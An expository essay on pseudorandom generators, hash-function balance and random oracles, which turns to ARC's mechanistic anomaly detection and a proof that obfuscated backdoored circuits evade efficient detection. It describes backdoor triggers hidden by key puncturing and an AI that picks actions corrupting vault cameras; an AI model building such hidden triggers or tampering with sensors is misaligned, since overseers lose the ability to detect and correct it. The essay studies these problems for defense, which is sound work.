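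So the AND of the first two output bits is 1 with probability 1/4, to within ε, as the presumption of independence would predict. The average number of 1s in a 256-bit output differs from 128 by at most 256 × 2^-30, or about 0.0000002. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986) point out in *How to Construct Random Functions* that any efficient randomized computation gives almost the same results when it uses a generator's output instead of coin flips. This is why cryptographers trust the deterministic version of Monte Carlo estimation that Christiano and colleagues describe.

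The bound is much less useful for rare events, because the permitted error is a fixed amount, not a fraction of the event's probability. A random 256-bit string is all zeros with probability 2^-256, but security with ε = 2^-30 guarantees only that the generator produces all zeros on at most about 2^98 of its 2^128 seeds. The presumption of independence gives a far sharper estimate, a chance of about 2^-128 that at least one seed does so.

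### Unpredictability and Yao's theorem

Reading one bit at a time is a weak test, and so are many classical statistical tests. Goldreich and colleagues mention the linear congruential generator, which multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, and takes the remainder after dividing by a third constant. Its numbers have many of the statistical properties of random ones, but efficient algorithms can compute the next number from the preceding ones without being given the constants. They also mention a generator by Adi Shamir for which computing the next number is as hard as inverting the RSA function, a standard building block of encryption, but the leading bits of that number may still be easy to predict.

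Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter requirement, the next-bit test. An efficient algorithm takes the first i bits of an output and guesses bit i + 1. A generator passes if, for every position, no such algorithm is right noticeably more than half the time. As Goldreich and colleagues state Andrew Yao's theorem, a generator passes every next-bit test if and only if it passes every efficient statistical test. They add that Yao explicitly stated only that generators that pass the next-bit tests pass all the others, though his proof contains the ideas for the full equivalence.

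The easy direction is that pseudorandomness implies next-bit unpredictability. Given an algorithm that predicts bit i + 1 of the generator's output from the first i bits with probability 1/2 + δ, a distinguisher can run it on the first i bits of a string and accept if the guess is correct. On random strings the guess is correct with probability exactly 1/2, so the distinguisher's advantage is δ.

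The other direction uses a hybrid argument. Suppose a distinguisher D has advantage δ on m-bit strings and accepts generated strings more often than random ones. (If it accepts them less often, we can swap its answers.) For each i from 0 to m, let p_i be the probability that D accepts a hybrid string made of the first i bits of a generated string followed by m − i coin flips. The hybrid is entirely random when i = 0 and entirely generated when i = m, so p_m − p_0 = δ. This difference is the sum of the m steps p_i − p_{i−1}, so at least one step is δ/m or more.

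If the step from i to i + 1 is the large one, the predictor takes the first i bits of an output, picks a random bit b as a candidate for the next one, fills the remaining positions with coin flips, and runs D on the result. The predictor guesses b if D accepts and the opposite bit otherwise. When b matches the true next bit, D accepts with probability p_(i+1). Averaged over both values of b, D accepts with probability p_i. These two probabilities imply that the guess is correct with probability 1/2 + p_(i+1) − p_i, which is at least 1/2 + δ/m.

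For the tiny XOR generator, the four acceptance probabilities are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. All of the advantage comes at the third bit, which the predictor gets right every time. The general guarantee is much weaker. A distinguisher with an advantage of 1 percent on 256-bit strings guarantees only a predictor that is right about 50.004 percent of the time. Blum and Micali originally tested for a fixed margin over one half, and Yao replaced it with one that shrinks as the seed grows. Goldreich and colleagues call this change crucial to the theorem. It is needed because the distinguisher's advantage is divided by m, so a fixed advantage guarantees only a predictor whose margin approaches zero as the output gets longer.

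Bogdanov and Rosen also use hybrids to handle repeated samples. If one output gives a distinguisher an advantage of at most ε, then q outputs from independent seeds give it at most qε. For example, when ε is 2^-30, a distinguisher that counts the 1s in a given position over a million outputs has an advantage of at most about 0.001.

### The output bits are not independent

A generator's output is not literally random, although the usual justification for balance treats it as if it were. A generator with 128-bit seeds can never produce most 256-bit strings, whereas independent, balanced bits would produce all of them equally often.

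Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, shows how large the departure is. 256 independent coin flips have 256 bits of entropy, but anything computed from a 128-bit seed has at most 128. This total is the sum of the uncertainty left in each bit once the earlier bits are known, so each of the 256 output bits contributes at most half a bit on average. The best guess at a bit with h bits of uncertainty is wrong with probability at most h/2. A predictor with unlimited computing power that sees the earlier bits would therefore be wrong at most a quarter of the time on average, and would get at least 192 of the 256 bits right.

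An efficient predictor for the same generator would get about 128 right. The output bits are very strongly related, but using those relations might require something like trying all 2^128 seeds. Security guarantees only that no efficient test can exploit them. Treating the output as random is therefore a good way to estimate averages of efficient functions, even though it describes the output badly.

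A secure generator is hard to build because its rule must be easy to compute and its outputs must still pass for a random selection. The small number of possible outputs is not an obstacle by itself. Bogdanov and Rosen explain this for pseudorandom functions, which are collections of functions from which a secret key selects one. If somebody chose 2^n functions at random, no efficient test could distinguish a function in this collection from a truly random one, even though the collection would be a tiny fraction of all functions. But there would almost certainly be no efficient way to compute the chosen functions. The same applies to a random list of 2^128 strings.

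### What the proof leaves unexplained

The proof of near-balance is short because its premise already includes its conclusion. Security is a claim about every circuit of size t or less, including the circuit that reads one bit. Anyone who doubts that the bit is balanced has at least as much reason to doubt that the generator is secure. Balance is also a far weaker claim than security, as the XOR generator shows, so it would be odd if people were confident in balance only because they were confident in security.

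The proof is also the same for every secure generator, however the generator works, so it doesn't identify an operation that makes the output bits balanced. The derivation for SHA-256 traces the balance of each new state word to the addition of h. That derivation's weakness is the presumption of independence, which Christiano and colleagues describe as the only heuristic step in their examples.

Suppose someone discovers that a particular output bit is 1 on 50.1 percent of seeds because of a relation that everyone had overlooked. The theorem that secure generators have nearly balanced bits would still be true, but it would no longer apply to this generator and couldn't be used to derive the new figure. The heuristic explanation would be wrong, but one could add the new relation to it and obtain 50.1 percent.

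Some generators come with a more informative proof. Blum and Micali built one on the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent x given the remainder when g^x is divided by a large prime. Goldreich and colleagues report that anyone who could predict the generator's next bit noticeably better than chance could use the predictor to solve this problem for a corresponding share of primes. This proof does depend on the generator's structure, and it replaces an assumption about one generator with an assumption about a well-studied problem. But it still explains why a bit is balanced by what would follow if someone could exploit a bias.

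An unconditional proof of security is a long way off. Secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Proving that they exist would at least prove that P does not equal NP, because if P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could find a seed that fits the output.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops the idea that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, a requirement that resembles the next-bit test. It is weaker than Yao's requirement in one respect, because it covers only the estimator's own predictions and not those of every efficient algorithm.

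### A hash function without a key

The definition of a generator applies to a single public function because the seed is random and hidden. One could therefore assume that SHA-256, restricted to 128-bit messages, is a secure generator that stretches 128 bits to 256. The leftmost bit of the digest would then be 1 for very nearly half of those messages. This assumption is meaningful, but it goes beyond the security properties that NIST claims for SHA-256, and it covers only random messages that stay secret.

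People mostly use hash functions on inputs they can see. A distinguisher that has both an input and its output can compute the input's SHA-256 hash and compare the two. They always match if the output came from SHA-256, and match with probability 2^-256 if it came from a random function. Bogdanov and Rosen therefore write that it makes no sense to require pseudorandomness of a single fixed function, and they define it for keyed collections of functions. The key is chosen at random and kept secret, and the distinguisher can query the function on inputs of its choice.

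Block (2026), in a lecture on advanced cryptography, gives two reasons why the distinguisher may only query the function's values and not read its program. First, the program contains the key. Second, a truly random function with n-bit inputs and m-bit outputs can take m × 2^n bits to write down, so any function short enough for the distinguisher to read would almost certainly not be the random one.

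For a keyed collection that is secure in this sense, both averages from the first section are near one half. On any given input, an output bit must be 1 for close to half of the keys, since a distinguisher can query that input and read the bit. The toy collection whose two functions always return 0 and always return 1 also meets this condition, but comparing the bits on two random inputs rules it out. If a function's input share is p, the two bits agree with probability 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)^2, apart from a negligible correction, while for a random function they agree half the time. So the average of (p − 1/2)^2 over all keys is at most about ε/2. With ε = 2^-30, the input share for a typical key is within about 0.002 percentage points of one half.

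SHA-256 has no key, so a result about typical keys applies to it only if there is some reason to consider it typical. The usual way around this problem is to regard the standard function as a random choice from a larger collection. Rogaway (2007) examines this approach in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, using the older hash function SHA-1 as his example. One could treat SHA-1's 160-bit starting value as the key, but NIST never claimed to have picked that value at random, and its first digits, 67452301 EFCDAB89, do not look random. One could also imagine that NIST drew the whole design from a larger collection of hash functions, but NIST never claimed that either, and nobody knows what the other functions would be.

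Rogaway's own concern is collision resistance, for which the lack of a key causes an even more basic problem. SHA-1 has more possible inputs than outputs, so two different inputs must share an output, and a very short program with such a pair written into it could print the pair. The claim that no efficient algorithm finds a collision in SHA-1 is therefore strictly false, as it would be for any other function of this kind. People mean that no human being knows such an algorithm. *A footnote on collision-resistance* makes the same observation about SHA-512, and adds that researchers avoid the difficulty by insisting on keys, a requirement that has nothing to do with how people use hash functions.

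Rogaway's solution is to require each theorem to give an explicit procedure that turns any attack on a protocol into a collision in its hash function, so that anyone who knows an attack also knows a collision. A conventional theorem would state only that if an efficient attack exists, so does an efficient way to find collisions. For a hash function without a key, this is trivially true, because an efficient way to find collisions always exists.

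The problem with collisions does not arise for balance, because a claim such as "the input share of SHA-256 lies within 2^-60 of one half" is true or false regardless of what anyone knows. The proof of near-balance already has the form that Rogaway recommends, because anyone who knows of a biased output bit also knows a distinguisher that reads this bit. For SHA-256, we lack a premise from which balance would follow.

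### The random oracle model

Cryptographers often fill this gap with a random oracle, the imaginary coin-flipper from the first section. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) describes the method. A designer first proves that a protocol is secure when everyone, including the attacker, can query one truly random function. The designer then replaces that function with a real hash function such as SHA-256 and publishes its description. In the imagined setting, the balance of an output bit needs no explanation because each bit is a coin flip, but replacing the random function with a real one would need a justification.

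Canetti and colleagues show that no general justification is possible. For a single function f, a simple counterexample is a scheme in which someone holds a secret and, on receiving any message m, asks the oracle for its value on m and reveals the secret if the answer is f(m). With a random oracle and 256-bit outputs, each message reveals the secret with probability 2^-256, but if f replaces the oracle, every message reveals it.

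Designing the protocol first and only then choosing a function at random from a large collection does not avoid this. Each function in the collection has a public description s, and anyone can compute the function's value on s. With a random oracle, it is practically impossible to find an input that forms a matching pair of this kind with the oracle's answer. With the real function it is trivial, because s is such an input. Canetti and colleagues modify a digital signature scheme so that it works normally for most messages but reveals the signing key whenever the message and its hash form a matching pair. They then extend the construction to cover all collections at once, which gives signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every efficiently computable replacement.

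Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi call these schemes unnatural, but they disagree about what the schemes imply for the random oracle model. Canetti concludes that the model is a bad abstraction for analyzing security. Goldreich considers it useful at most as a sanity check that can expose bad designs. Halevi would still rather see standards built on schemes with a proof in the model than on schemes without one, and he finds it unsatisfying that theory does not explain why the method has worked so well.

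More recent counterexamples are closer to practice. The Fiat–Shamir transformation takes a proof in which a verifier asks random questions and replaces the questions with hash values, so the prover can produce the proof alone. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, apply it to a standard protocol that people have used to verify computations in practice. For every hash function, they construct a circuit for which they can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. According to *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the situation is still highly contrived and is not expected to lead to practical attacks.

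These counterexamples give little reason to doubt that the leftmost bit of SHA-256 is balanced. The schemes of Canetti and colleagues fail because an attacker can use the function's description as an input, and counting 1s over all inputs doesn't involve choosing an input this way. Their first example also looks like an ordinary heuristic argument. Someone who knows nothing about the oracle or f presumes that their values on m are unrelated, and estimates a probability of 2^-256 that they agree. The estimate changes to 1 once they learn that the two functions are the same. The counterexamples do show that we can't treat the hash function as random for every question.

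### Guarantees that need no assumption

For some functions, we can prove that the output bits are balanced without assuming that the function is secure. The simplest examples are permutations, which produce each possible output exactly once. AES with any given key is a permutation of the 2^128 possible 128-bit blocks, so each output bit is 1 for exactly 2^127 inputs. This doesn't depend on AES being secure, since the function that returns its input unchanged is also a permutation. Perfect balance is one small way in which a permutation differs from a random function. Another is that a permutation never repeats an output, while a random function on 128-bit blocks has about a 39 percent chance of repeating one within 2^64 different inputs.

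Generators can also have unconditional guarantees against restricted classes of tests. Bogdanov and Rosen list several restrictions, such as limits on how many values a test may read or what it may compute from them. They note that a proof against a restricted class can increase confidence in designs whose full security is only conjectured. Two generators that stretch 128 bits to 256 illustrate what such proofs can achieve.

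The first generator uses a finite field with 256 elements, which are 8-bit values that can be added and multiplied by the usual rules of algebra. It splits the seed into sixteen such values and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most 15. It then evaluates the polynomial at all 256 elements and outputs the first bit of each result. For any sixteen distinct points and any sixteen target values, exactly one such polynomial takes those values at those points. The polynomial's values at any sixteen points are therefore uniform and independent, and so are the corresponding output bits, which makes the generator 16-wise independent. Every output bit is exactly balanced, and a test that reads at most sixteen bits has an advantage of zero.

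But 256 bits computed from 128 cannot all be independent. Addition in this field is XOR, and each output bit is the XOR of certain seed bits, so any 129 output bits include some whose XOR is always 0. Anyone can find which ones by linear algebra, without knowing the seed, and computing their XOR gives an advantage of 1/2.

A small-bias generator passes all tests of this kind, because the XOR of any chosen set of its output bits is nearly balanced. One construction splits the seed into two 64-bit halves, x and y, and treats x as an element of a field with 2^64 elements. For each i from 0 to 255, it computes x^i, counts the positions in which both x^i and y have a 1, and outputs 1 if the count is odd. XORing several output bits gives the same result as adding the corresponding powers of x and doing the count once with their sum. If that sum is not zero, exactly half of the values of y give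 a 1. The sum is a polynomial in x of degree at most 255, so it is zero for at most 255 of the 2^64 values of x. Every XOR of output bits is therefore 1 with a probability within 2^-57 of one half. This bound is much tighter than the one ε = 2^-30 gave for a single bit, and it requires no assumption.

This generator is nevertheless insecure. The 65 powers from x^0 to x^64 are strings of only 64 bits, so some of them must XOR to zero. Each output bit after the first 64 is therefore the XOR of a fixed selection of the 64 bits before it. The selection depends on the seed, so no XOR test chosen in advance detects the pattern. But the first 128 output bits give enough linear equations to find a selection that works, and a predictor can then compute every remaining bit.

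In both generators, the algebra that makes the proof possible also makes the output predictable. If SHA-256 used only XORs and rotations, each output bit would be the XOR of some input bits and perhaps a constant, so it would be easy to prove that the bit was either constant or exactly balanced. The carries, Ch and Maj break these linear relations, which also removes the easy proof of balance.

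## Why the presumption cannot be checked on one output

The guarantees so far are about averages over many inputs or seeds. Suppose instead that someone receives a single 256-bit string, y, and has to decide whether it is right to treat it as 256 coin flips. The string may really have come from coin flips, or it may have come from a pseudorandom generator G that stretches a 128-bit seed, in which case its bits are strongly related. We call a test that tries to decide this for one string a per-output check.

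A perfect check accepts y exactly when some seed produces it, so it accepts every string that G generates. It accepts a string of 256 coin flips with probability at most 2^-128, because G can produce no more than that fraction of all 256-bit strings. The gap between these two probabilities is the check's advantage as a distinguisher. This advantage is almost 1, so G would not be secure if the check were efficient.

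Security also rules out checks that are only slightly useful. Suppose a fair coin decides whether y is generated by G or random. A check with advantage ε then gives the right answer with probability 1/2 + ε/2. If G is secure with ε = 2^-30, an efficient check is right with probability at most 1/2 + 2^-31, an improvement over guessing of about one in two billion.

The inefficient check runs G on every seed and compares the results with y. That can take 2^128 runs, and a machine that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need about ten trillion years. Preparing a list of all the outputs in advance doesn't help, because a distinguisher's size includes any table built into it.

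The string y contains all the information needed to judge whether it came from the generator G. If we start from even odds and different seeds give different outputs, finding that y is one of G's outputs shifts the odds to 2^128 to 1 in favor of the generator, and finding that it isn't one rules the generator out. Someone with unlimited computing power would be practically certain either way, but someone with a realistic amount would still be at even odds.

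This difficulty comes from G's security, not from its being deterministic. If G printed its seed twice, one could check y by comparing its two halves. The small-bias generator from the previous section is nearly as easy to check, because anyone can compute the second half of its output from the first.

For SHA-256, the question also depends on which messages we allow. With 128-bit messages, the count is the same as for G. With 256-bit messages, there are as many messages as possible digests, and if SHA-256 resembles a random function, about 63 percent of all 256-bit strings are the digest of at least one message. Even a perfect check would then accept 63 percent of coin-flip strings, so its advantage would be 0.37. If we allow messages of any length that SHA-256 supports, probably every 256-bit string is the digest of some message, and a perfect check would accept them all.

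### What the checker sees

All of this assumes that the checker sees only y. Someone who also knows that the hash input was "abc" can recompute the digest, confirm that it came from SHA-256, and be certain of its leftmost bit.

Someone who checks the bit on one input learns almost nothing about whether one half was the right estimate. Estimating the share of inputs that give a 1 from a single digest has a standard error of about 50 percentage points. The checker can also record every intermediate bit in all sixty-four rounds, but that doesn't show whether the bits are independent, because independence depends on how two bits vary together across inputs. In the three-input circuit from the section on SHA-256, the input (1, 1, 0) makes both AND gates output 1. This happens more often than it would if the gates were independent, but nobody could tell that from one run.

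One might still look for strange patterns in a run, such as a gate receiving a combination of inputs that it would rarely receive on random data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) presents an obstacle that Thomas Read discovered. The paper studies backdoors, which are changes that make a function behave differently on a secret input called the trigger. In Read's example, the original formula returns the AND of its last two input bits. The altered formula gives the same output on every input except the trigger, whose bits are all 1 apart from a final 0.

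The obvious way to write the altered formula includes an AND of every bit but the last. With 21 input bits, that AND is 1 on about one random input in a million, so a checker would notice when it was 1. Read rearranged the formula so that every gate receives each combination of its two inputs at least one time in eight. Even on the trigger, each gate therefore receives a common combination. Rewriting a formula can thus change whether an exceptional input looks exceptional, just as rewriting Ch and Maj changed the estimate that mean propagation gave for them.

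A checker that sees only y cannot check the presumption, even if it knows everything about the program that uses y. Suppose that program is a circuit C that reads a 256-bit string and computes whether it has more 1s than 0s. The checker can inspect every gate of C, but C contains neither G nor any record of where its input came from.

The barrier disappears if the computation under study includes the generator. The whole program then takes a seed s, computes G(s), and passes the result to C. The seed is now an input, so the checker can run G on it once and confirm where y came from. The strings and C are the same as before, and the only change is that the computation starts one step earlier.

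### Whether a behavior occurs for its usual reason

ARC cares about single cases because of a proposal called mechanistic anomaly detection, which is to explain something a neural network usually does and then check whether each new instance happens for the same reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", ARC's name for the problem of finding out what a model knows.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and in all the training data the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Someone then considers a new plan, and the model again predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. The plan might keep the diamond safe, or it might lead to a robber replacing it with a fake.

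The usual explanation would be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation doesn't apply if the robber has swapped the diamond between two video frames, even though the picture is identical. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* poses the same problem in a simpler world, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Some patterns of activity occur because a glider, a small shape that travels diagonally, passes from one place to another, while others occur by coincidence. Knowing about gliders lets the imaginary scientists estimate how often a pattern appears, but they would also like to tell from one instance whether a glider caused it.

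ARC states the general problem for a function f, which combines a model with some property of its output, and a set of training inputs on which f varies around an average. The problem is to determine, for a new input, how much of the difference between f's value and the average comes from the reasons that normally make f vary. For the leftmost bit of SHA-256, the average is about one half, so the difference is always about plus or minus one half. The derivation in terms of uniform words explains the average, but it can't explain why "abc" gives a 1 and the 56-letter test message gives a 0 without running the function on both.

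ARC sketches how a check might work when a behavior has several causes. Suppose three reasons account for 70, 29.9 and 0.1 percent of the training cases in which the diamond appears safe, and the designers are confident that tampering accounts for less than 1 percent. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99 percent of the cases could be the full set of reasons that don't involve tampering. The first two reasons form such a set, so a new case that depends on the third raises an alarm. A case that depends on the second does not, because leaving out the second reason would leave only 70.1 percent of the cases covered.

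This method produces false alarms. If the behavior has a billion equally common reasons and the threshold is one in a billion, the check can leave out any one of them, so every case looks suspicious. A worse problem arises if nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, because a clever defense against a real robber would then be as novel as tampering with the cameras, and the check might flag both. In experiments in 2025, no anomaly detector worked across all the models and tasks.

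### The conjecture that distinct mechanisms can be told apart

Mechanistic anomaly detection can work in general only if there is always an efficient way to tell apart two reasons for the same behavior. In 2022, ARC's main plan was to show that such a way always exists. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano conjectures that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently. He had no candidate counterexample, which would be a function f that clearly returns 1 for different reasons on different inputs, with no known efficient way to tell which reason applies.

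Christiano was nonetheless skeptical, and put the chance at about 20 percent that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected sensor tampering. A claim about every possible circuit would have consequences across number theory and the study of dynamical systems, and he had not seen anything like it before. The lack of counterexamples was weak evidence, since nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to look for one. He also knew of calculations that depend on a hidden structure without exposing it. For example, a determinant can show that a matching (a way to pair off two sets of items) exists without identifying the pairs.

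His hardest example is a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n, computes the remainder when a^n is divided by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. For n = 15 and a = 2 the remainder is 8, so 15 fails. Almost every composite number fails within a few random choices of a, but the exceptions, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

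The smallest composite number that passes the test for every integer a is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each of these primes gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So a^561 and a leave the same remainder on division by 3, by 11 and by 17, and therefore by 561. The test gives the same result for 561 as for a prime, even though 561 passes because of this coincidence among its factors and not because it lacks smaller ones.

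Someone who used the Fermat test as the definition of "prime" might search for primes with an additional property. If that property is rare among primes but common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Christiano's worry about AI has the same form. A system that searches for actions whose predicted results look good could choose actions that corrupt the cameras, and its own predictions might not distinguish these from actions whose results are actually good.

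Better tests do detect the difference. The Rabin–Miller test starts from a^(n−1), which leaves remainder 1 if n is prime, and keeps halving the exponent. For n = 561 and a = 2, the powers 2^560 and 2^280 both leave remainder 1, but 2^140 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 would have squares that leave remainder 1. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 must be composite. Primality is therefore not a counterexample to the conjecture.

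Primality testing does show that an efficient discriminator can exist without anyone being able to find it. People knew the Fermat test long before they had a reliable test, which Christiano dates to the 1970s. He sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into the stronger Rabin–Miller test automatically. Rabin–Miller is also more complicated, so a learning process that found the Fermat test might never reach it. He is somewhat more hopeful about a randomized version of AKS, another primality test. It replaces a with a + X, where X is a variable, and checks whether (a + X)^n equals a + X^n modulo n, simplifying as it goes by setting some small power of X equal to 1. One could perhaps describe this test by specifying which parts of the Fermat test to randomize. If that description were shorter than the Fermat test, finding the discriminator might be no harder than finding the original test.

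Anomaly detection requires finding an efficient discriminator, but it would be worse if none existed. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that even perfect labels would then be useless. Someone could know whether the diamond was really safe in every training example and still be unable to train a model to report it, because the model would have no efficient function to learn. Interpretability research would have the same problem.

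### Whether a generator is a counterexample

Generated strings and coin flips may seem to be the example that Christiano was missing. The function C returns 1 if a string has more 1s than 0s, which is true of many strings of each kind. The two kinds are produced in completely different ways, but if G is secure, no efficient test can distinguish them.

The conjecture is about how a function handles its input, and C counts 1s the same way wherever the string came from. ARC makes this distinction when it defines anomaly detection: an input from an unusual source may be processed normally, and an innocuous one abnormally. Coin flips also have a tiny chance of producing a string that G produces. C would then do the same thing at every gate for the random copy and the generated copy, so the difference between them can't lie in anything C does.

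The comparison with Carmichael numbers fails even if a defender of the counterexample ignores where y came from and asks only whether some seed produces it. Having such a seed is a fact about y itself, just as being a Carmichael number is a fact about n. But Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test far more often than other composites, and this excess needs a separate explanation. A secure generator's outputs pass any efficient test about as often as random strings do, so there is no excess for a second mechanism to explain.

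An insecure generator can supply a second mechanism. With the tiny XOR generator from the previous section, the XOR of the three output bits is always 0. It is reasonable to say that generated strings have an XOR of 0 because of how the generator works, and that random strings with an XOR of 0 have it by luck. Nobody can tell which explanation applies to a single string such as 110, because coin flips can also produce it. This is again a question about where the string came from, not about how the XOR test handled it.

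Anomaly detection is harder when a function contains both mechanisms and hides them. In the backdoor paper, Christiano and colleagues study this as a game. An attacker chooses a distribution over inputs and a function f. Someone draws a random trigger x* from that distribution, and the attacker then produces an altered function f* that disagrees with f on x* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. (This ε limits the attacker and is unrelated to a generator's security.) The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which. The trigger is random because inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if attackers could choose it.

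Some classes of functions, such as decision trees, have a good defense. A decision tree looks at one input bit at a time, branching left or right until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. An input that differs from almost all others has to reach a very deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, because many inputs reach a shallow leaf. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one random input in a million to a leaf at depth 30 or more. The defender can therefore follow the given input down the given tree and flag it if the leaf is too deep. This check works on a single input and takes no longer than running the tree once.

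Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for general circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that there is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator. Such an obfuscator rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behavior it started from. The attacker takes a keyed pseudorandom function with one output bit and obfuscates it to get f. After learning the trigger x*, the attacker "punctures" the key, producing a new key that works on every input except x* and leaves the output on x* looking like a coin flip. The altered circuit f* uses the punctured key, with the wrong bit for x* written in, and the attacker obfuscates it too.

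Suppose a third circuit uses the punctured key but has the correct bit written in for x*. It behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscator hides the difference between them. It differs from f* only in the written-in bit, and nobody who has only the punctured key can efficiently tell the correct bit from its opposite. An efficient defender therefore does at most negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win, just as brute force would identify the output of a generator.

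The same argument shows that the defender cannot tell the trigger from an ordinary input to f* itself. To the defender, f* paired with x* looks like f paired with a random input, and so does f* paired with a random input. Yet f* contains two mechanisms, one that computes the answer on ordinary inputs and one that reads out a stored bit on the trigger. A program with x* written into it would be an efficient discriminator, since it only has to compare each input with x*, but the defender has no efficient way to find that program from the finished circuit.

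Neither case is a full counterexample to Christiano's conjecture, read as a claim about whether a discriminator exists. A secure generator has no efficient discriminator, but the function that reads y handles it in only one way. The obfuscated circuit has two mechanisms and a discriminator, but nobody can find the discriminator by studying the circuit. This does rule out a general method that takes an arbitrary circuit and returns a working anomaly detector. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

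### What can still be claimed about a single case

One response is to explain averages instead of single cases. The previous section's guarantee about averages is enough if the goal is to explain why a generator's output bit is 1 half the time. ARC's research has moved in this direction. *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a neural network combined with a detector for catastrophic outputs and aims to estimate the average result over uniformly random inputs. The explanation of the network is used to improve that estimate and doesn't have to show why any particular output occurred.

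In a more recent overview, one ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and mostly on hold. He writes that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The plan he describes is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. If this succeeded, catastrophes would be rare, but an operator could not use the estimate to tell whether a particular action was catastrophic.

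We can also make a weaker claim about a single output y, that it passes certain efficient tests rather than that it is random. The tests must be chosen before anyone sees y, because for every string there is a small circuit that rejects only that string. Suppose we choose 1,000 tests, each of which rejects one random string in a million. Coin flips then fail at least one test no more than one time in a thousand. Running all the tests is itself an efficient test, so the output of a secure generator fails at most ε more often than that. Passing is therefore no evidence that y came from coin flips rather than a secure generator, but it does rule out many insecure generators.

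A new argument can overturn such a claim, just as it can overturn the estimates for SHA-256. If someone produces a seed s, a single run of G shows whether it generates y. If it does, the bits of y should no longer be treated as independent. For a heuristic estimator, the seed is an argument that is short and easy to check but extremely hard to find. There is no comparable argument that no seed produces y, since in general no known method of showing this is much better than trying every seed.

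The remaining option is to require access to the process that produced the input or the function. Checking the origin of y is trivial with a record of the seed. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who has the original, unpunctured key can easily detect their otherwise undetectable trigger. The defender computes the correct bit for the given input and compares it with the circuit's answer.

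This is a large part of why ARC wants to watch neural networks as they train. According to the same overview by an ARC researcher, if obfuscation can hide everything about an algorithm except its inputs and outputs, then analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the network, and to give that record to the estimator as advice. ARC doesn't yet know how to encode such structure in general, and the researcher says they have no non-trivial example of this kind that they fully understand.

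Such access is not always available. Someone who receives a string from a stranger has no record of how it was produced. If the stranger also supplies a seed, the same question applies to the seed, which may itself be the output of another generator with a shorter seed. SHA-256 is a better case because the whole function and the recipe for its constants are public. But the recipe gives no information about relations that the designers failed to notice.

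## How the presumption is tested and how it has failed

No efficient check on a single output can confirm the presumption, but a large sample of outputs can show that the presumption gives the wrong average. Suppose someone hashes 2^40 random messages, about 1.1 trillion, and records how often the leftmost bit of the digest is 1. The standard error of the observed share is one half divided by the square root of 2^40, which is 2^-21, or about one in two million. A bias of one in 100,000 would be about 21 standard errors, which is easy to detect. A bias of 2^-129, typical of a random function, would be far too small to detect with this sample.

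We can test many other predictions on the same digests, but we should expect more false alarms as we test more predictions. If all 256 output bits are balanced, an average of about 0.7 of them will land more than three standard errors from one half by chance. The presumption also implies that the XOR of any two output bits is 1 half the time, and about 88 of the 32,640 pairs should miss by more than three standard errors. Raising the threshold to six standard errors brings the expected number of false alarms among the pairs below 0.0001, and only doubles the smallest bias that counts as a failure.

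There are too many such predictions to test them all. Output bits can be XORed together in 2^256 − 1 combinations, and many more relations combine output bits with message bits. Anyone testing a sample has to choose which relations to look for, and the results give little evidence about the rest.

### Statistical test suites

Test suites collect relations that people have thought worth checking. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010) describes one of the best known, NIST's suite of fifteen tests. The simplest test divides the difference between the number of 1s and the number of 0s in a string by the square root of the string's length. The digest of "abc" has 120 ones and 136 zeros, so the result is 16/16, or 1. Coin flips give a result at least this large about 32 percent of the time, and the suite rejects a string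 only when that figure falls below 1 percent, so the digest passes. Other tests count runs of identical bits or check for patterns that occur too often.

A string of fair coin flips sometimes fails a test too. If the fifteen tests were independent and each rejected 1 percent of random strings, a random string would fail at least one about 14 percent of the time. People who use the suite therefore test many strings and check whether the number of failures is about what random strings would produce.

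Passing the suite is weak evidence of security. Bassham and colleagues write that statistical testing "cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis". For example, if someone encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with AES under a key of all zeros and joins the results, the string should pass every test in the suite, but anyone who guesses how it was made can reproduce all of it. A generator is secure only if no efficient distinguisher can tell its output from random bits, and the suite amounts to one fixed distinguisher.

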